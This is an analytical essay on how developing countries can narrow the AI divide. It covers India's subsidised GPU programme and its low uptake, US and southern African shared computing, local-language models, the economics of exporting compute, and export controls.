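If AI widens the gap between countries mainly because poorer ones use it less, their governments can help narrow it. By mid-2026, more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, according to the World Bank, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had done so. The main disagreement is over how much of the technology a country needs to own.

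### Adopt, adapt or advance

The World Bank expects most countries to benefit more from adapting AI than from adopting it or advancing the frontier, because imported models often fit local conditions badly. In Nigeria, a tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests because the data reflected those countries' medical norms. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients was much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different.

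A country can advance AI technology without building a frontier model. Malaysia assembled and manufactured chips for decades before a local company, SkyeChip, launched the country's first home-designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025.

To limit dependence, the World Bank recommends that national systems be interoperable, meaning that they work with many platforms and providers. A health ministry could keep its records in a standard format and connect them to AI through software that accepts any major model. If one supplier raised its price, the ministry could switch to another.

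Low switching costs protect customers by limiting how much their current supplier can charge. Suppose two suppliers can offer the same service for $20 a month, and switching costs a customer $600. Over a year, the current supplier could charge up to $70 a month before the customer would save money by leaving. If switching cost $60, the limit would be $25.

Interoperability helps less when the same problem affects every supplier. A chip shortage raises costs for all of them, and a US government order could bind every American company. The ministry would then need a supplier from another country or an open-weight model it could run itself. The World Bank warns that open-weight models may become scarcer, because the share of newly released notable models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

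### The case for sovereignty

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to build, run and control AI without permission from a foreign company or government. Its supporters argue that a country that only adapts other people's models remains exposed to suppliers who can raise prices, withdraw access or follow their own government's orders.

*AI, Innovation and the Public Good*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls strategic investment in AI research essential for making independent progress and relying less on big technology companies. *Artificial Intelligence as Economic Infrastructure*, in the Cornell Policy Review, argues that countries that keep paying to run foreign models develop less expertise of their own. Governments accept these arrangements because their budgets are tight and they want quick results, and weak regulators have little power to negotiate. Brookings' *How to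 bridge the global AI divide* (2026) adds that when poorer countries' data is processed abroad, companies elsewhere get most of the value.

There is some evidence for each of the three risks. An executive at Juspay, an Indian payments company, said that the usage allowances in AI subscriptions had fallen to a fifth of their peak as suppliers tried to make the plans profitable, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Anthropic has cut off companies because of who owns them, and American rules have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China.

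These risks are greatest with closed models, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. A country still needs chips to run an open-weight model, so the case for sovereignty is stronger for computing power than for models. However, few countries can make advanced chips. According to Digital India, an Indian government website, GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) reports that the main Indian projects, including those of Reliance, Yotta and the model developer Sarvam, rely on Nvidia's chips. Owning the chips protects India from suddenly losing access to computing power, but only until it needs newer ones.

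### India's subsidised computing programme

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar, the rate used for all conversions here. Private cloud companies, rather than the government, buy most of the chips and bid to supply them at the lowest hourly price. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for time on the chips, and the government typically pays 40 to 60 percent of the bill.

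Official announcements emphasize how many chips have been "onboarded", meaning that a company has agreed to supply them. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) gives that number, and Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reports how many had been installed earlier. The website veda.ng compares the announcements with parliamentary records and press reports. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives a more recent count of approved projects.

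| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Original target | 10,000 chips | 2024 |
| Chips that companies had agreed to supply | 38,231 | March 2026 |
| Chips installed | about 17,300 of 34,333 approved | June 2025 |
| Chips assigned to users | 12,638 of 33,099 committed | reported by August 2026 |
| Chips in use | 7,418 of 33,099 committed | reported by August 2026 |
| Money the mission had received | ₹401 crore ($45 million), 3.9% of the budget | February 2026 |
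| Projects approved for subsidised compute | 237 | August 2026 |

The figures for assigned and used chips come from a letter that the Economic Times reported, and the government has not published them. If they are right, users were running only 22 percent of the chips that companies had committed.

The 237 projects had approval for 9.3 million GPU-hours, enough to keep 38,231 chips busy for about ten days. This total probably leaves out the largest projects. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, a page on the mission's website, puts the subsidies allocated at ₹1,326 crore, which would be more than ₹1,400 for each of the 9.3 million hours, about nine times the hourly price of an H100. Sarvam's reported allocation of 4,096 H100s for six months would alone come to about 18 million hours.

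Officials often quote a price of ₹65 (72 cents) an hour, but this applies to less powerful chips. An H100 costs ₹153 ($1.70) an hour on demand, before the subsidy. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and small firms.

A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). Yet later that month the newspaper found that private companies were waiting three to four months for chips. Juspay had the money for more chips but couldn't get them.

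The terms of the public programme may explain why chips stood idle while companies queued. Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, quotes a cloud consultant who warned that a seven-day limit on leases puts fine-tuning runs at risk. The head of a research body at the Indian Institute of Science told Singh that many of the chips suit inference better than training, and cited past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a public supercomputer for AI. A company that serves customers all day needs reliable access to chips for months. Use was also low in South Korea, where 51.8 percent of 10,104 government-allocated GPUs were in use in September, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*.

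India's government has responded by letting suppliers sell computing time abroad at prices above the subsidised rate. It has also promised to buy five years of GPU time in its latest bidding round. The round covers 10,000 chips, though the government had promised in February to add 20,000, according to Elets eGov. Using the 10,000 chips continuously for five years would take 438 million GPU-hours, which would cost ₹5,037 crore at the earlier average price of about ₹115 an hour. That is almost half of the mission's budget. The guarantee should attract suppliers, but the public would pay for any chips that sit idle.

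Critics also question the emphasis on chips. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that computing power, which takes over 40 percent of the mission's budget, is getting cheaper without India's help, while data in Indian languages remains scarce. The price of a given AI result has fallen quickly, but chip rents rose in early 2026, so a start-up that needs a chip now can't count on falling prices. His point about data is stronger, because foreign companies have less reason to collect good text in India's smaller languages than to make faster chips.

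### Shared computing in the United States and southern Africa

The United States has tried to narrow the divide between universities and companies with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power, data and software. It began as a pilot in January 2024, with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the programme is becoming permanent, according to GovExec (2026). The National Science Foundation, which runs NAIRR, says the programme has supported more than 800 research projects and has over 25 private partners.

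In September 2026, the agency awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the programme's operations centre (Bruch, 2026). That is $7 million a year for coordination, support and training. A separate $100 million programme will start with ten regional AI infrastructure hubs, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

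These sums can pay for a great deal of research on existing models, but all $135 million would cover little more than a quarter of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. The programme is therefore better suited to helping a professor with four old graphics cards than to helping universities train frontier models. But the number of projects doesn't show whether it has helped such professors or mainly heavy users, who Gelles and colleagues warned would be most eager for subsidised compute. The partners also donate some of the resources, so researchers depend partly on the companies whose dominance the programme is meant to offset.

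South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing allocates time on a publicly owned facility to researchers and institutions throughout the Southern African Development Community, a group of neighbouring countries. Sharing suits small countries because one university may need many chips for a month and then none for the rest of the year. If 12 universities each needed 100 chips for a different month, they would have to buy 1,200 chips separately but could share 100. In practice their busy months would overlap, so the saving would be smaller.

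Brookings presents the centre as a model for the region but gives no figures for its budget, chips or users. The design looks sensible, but without them nobody can tell whether the centre has served more people per dollar than India's programme. Remote users also need good internet connections, which many African institutions lack.

### Models for local languages

A developer can make a model for local languages by training one from scratch or by training an open-weight model further on local text. Training from scratch lets the developer choose all the data and design a tokenizer that handles local scripts efficiently. Adapting an existing model costs much less, but the new model usually keeps the original's tokenizer and licence and many of its biases.

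| Model | Where | How its developers built it |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam (30 and 105 billion parameters) | India | From scratch |
| InkubaLM | Sub-Saharan Africa | From scratch, in five African languages |
| Latam-GPT | Latin America | By adapting existing open models |
| SEA-LION | Southeast Asia | By adapting existing open models |

In the World Bank's classification, training from scratch covers projects with very different ambitions. Lelapa AI's InkubaLM is a compact model for particular language tasks in Swahili, isiXhosa, Yoruba, Hausa and isiZulu. Sarvam's models are meant for general use, but they still took far less computing power to train than a frontier model. If Sarvam used its whole reported allocation, with the chips running at 40 percent of full speed, it could have done about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The reported cost was ₹247 crore,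 or $27 million.

The government paid ₹99 crore of that bill ($11 million) as debt that it can convert into shares. The shares would amount to 1 to 2 percent of Sarvam, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. At the $1.5 billion valuation in the company's funding round, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Few other computing subsidies give the public a share of the profits.

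The evidence that these models work better than foreign ones is weak. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* says that models from the Indian programme beat leading frontier models on regional benchmarks "in some cases", especially at understanding documents. The World Bank says that models such as Latam-GPT and SEA-LION can "sometimes" do better in local languages than the largest global models. Both phrases are too vague to show how often this happens, and either could mean one task in ten. Independent comparisons are scarce. A convincing one would use questions that native speakers wrote and developers had never seen, and it would need repeating because newer general models may overtake the local ones.

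Sarvam now plans to help customers run open-weight models, including several from China, according to Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*. It may be selling what customers want, since many Indian start-ups adapt existing models because they can't afford to train their own. Some critics object that a company with public support should not build a business on foreign models. India may also gain more from what it learns by training a model than from the model itself, though no one has measured this.

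### Selling computing power abroad

Some developing countries hope to earn money from AI by turning cheap electricity into computing power and selling it over the internet. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, tests this idea with a trade model of 85 countries. As in standard trade theory, buyers choose the cheapest source after adding the costs of trade, but no country can sell more than its capacity allows. In simplified form,

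delivered cost = production cost × delay factor × (1 + distrust premium)

The delay factor reflects the time data takes to travel, which matters more for a chatbot than for a training run. The distrust premium is the extra cost buyers attach to computing in a country whose government or laws they don't trust. It differs for each pair of countries. Lokshin also corrects electricity prices for subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are.

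Hardware accounts for about 90 percent of the cost of an hour of computing, and chips cost roughly the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. For example, if hardware costs $1.80 an hour, and electricity and buildings cost 10 cents in one country and 35 cents in another, the totals are $1.90 and $2.15, a difference of 13 percent. If buyers distrust the cheaper country enough to treat its computing as 15 percent more expensive, its effective cost rises to $2.19 and they buy from the other country.

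Financing can have the same effect. Lokshin compares large cloud companies in rich countries with locally financed operators in developing ones. If the local operators pay 10 percentage points more for capital, an hour on a GPU costs them 29 cents more, about four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. As a rough check, an extra 10 percent a year on $25,000 of equipment is $2,500, or 29 cents for each hour of the year.

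Investment so far fits the model. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centres, half a percent of the capacity of a one-gigawatt site, and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, but rank in the middle on cost. This is compatible with investors preferring sites that can be connected to power quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers connection speed the most important factor, because expensive chips lose value while they sit without electricity.

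Lokshin concludes that countries need enforceable data laws, stable regulation, reliable power contracts and access to finance more than they need cheap electricity. The size of the distrust premium is the most uncertain part of the analysis, since buyers rarely state it as a price. A country could also avoid the financing problem by inviting an American company to fund and build the data centre. The data centre might then be able to compete, but most of the profit would leave the country.

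Several large projects show that investors will consider developing countries, although the projects are at very different stages. Armenia is installing 50,000 GPUs as part of a $4 billion investment. Google has committed $15 billion to India, while OpenAI's $25 billion complex in Argentina was still a proposal.

### What governments can afford

The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (November 2026) argues on fiscal grounds against ambitious national AI programmes. Many developing countries already have high public debt, and governments often mismeasure the full cost of supporting the AI industry. The article recommends better governance and conditions that let businesses use existing AI productively.

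The cost of a tax break can go unnoticed because it does not appear in a budget as spending. The World Bank describes a tax holiday for foreign cloud providers and data centre operators that lasts until 2047. If a data centre made $100 million in profit a year and the normal tax rate were 25 percent, a 20-year holiday would cost the government $500 million. The World Bank also warns that countries may undercut one another to attract the same investors. A tax holiday is worth its cost only if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere and the project brings enough benefit through jobs, skills or cheaper computing.

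The fiscal argument is weaker against small programmes that pay only for what people use. India's mission had received just $45 million by February 2026, although its new five-year purchase commitments could cost much more. Adoption is also expensive, because it depends on reliable electricity and good schools. But these benefit people who never use AI, so a government that overestimates demand for AI wastes less money on them than on chips.

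### Export rules, Chinese offers and United Nations proposals

American policy on chip exports has changed quickly. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 allies buy advanced chips freely while capping sales to most other countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, just before companies had to comply. In July 2025, President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to software.

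The withdrawal removed a barrier for most developing countries, but it didn't help them pay for chips. Governments planning data centres, which take years to build, also saw the rules reversed within four months. Political ties still matter. The World Bank finds that countries that signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, have strong defence, economic and trade links with the United States.

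China is offering developing countries training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over how the world governs AI, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026), a report from a July conference in Shanghai. A former president of Mongolia said at the conference that his country was ready to develop AI with China and others. Such statements show interest, but evidence of delivery would be the number of people trained or chips installed. China's clearest contribution so far is its companies' open-weight models, which other countries can use without an agreement between governments.

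United Nations proposals have produced more principles than money. In September 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI, and member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which asked for ideas for voluntary funding to build AI skills and capacity. Neither document created a fund. *From Divide to Delivery*, from the American think tank CSIS, proposes that the World Bank and IMF make AI infrastructure a core part of their lending. This could lower the high interest rates in Lokshin's model, but governments would still have to repay the loans. If users ran only 22 percent of the chips, as the reported figures for India imply, each hour of use would have to cover about four and a half times as much of the hardware cost as it would if all the chips were in use.
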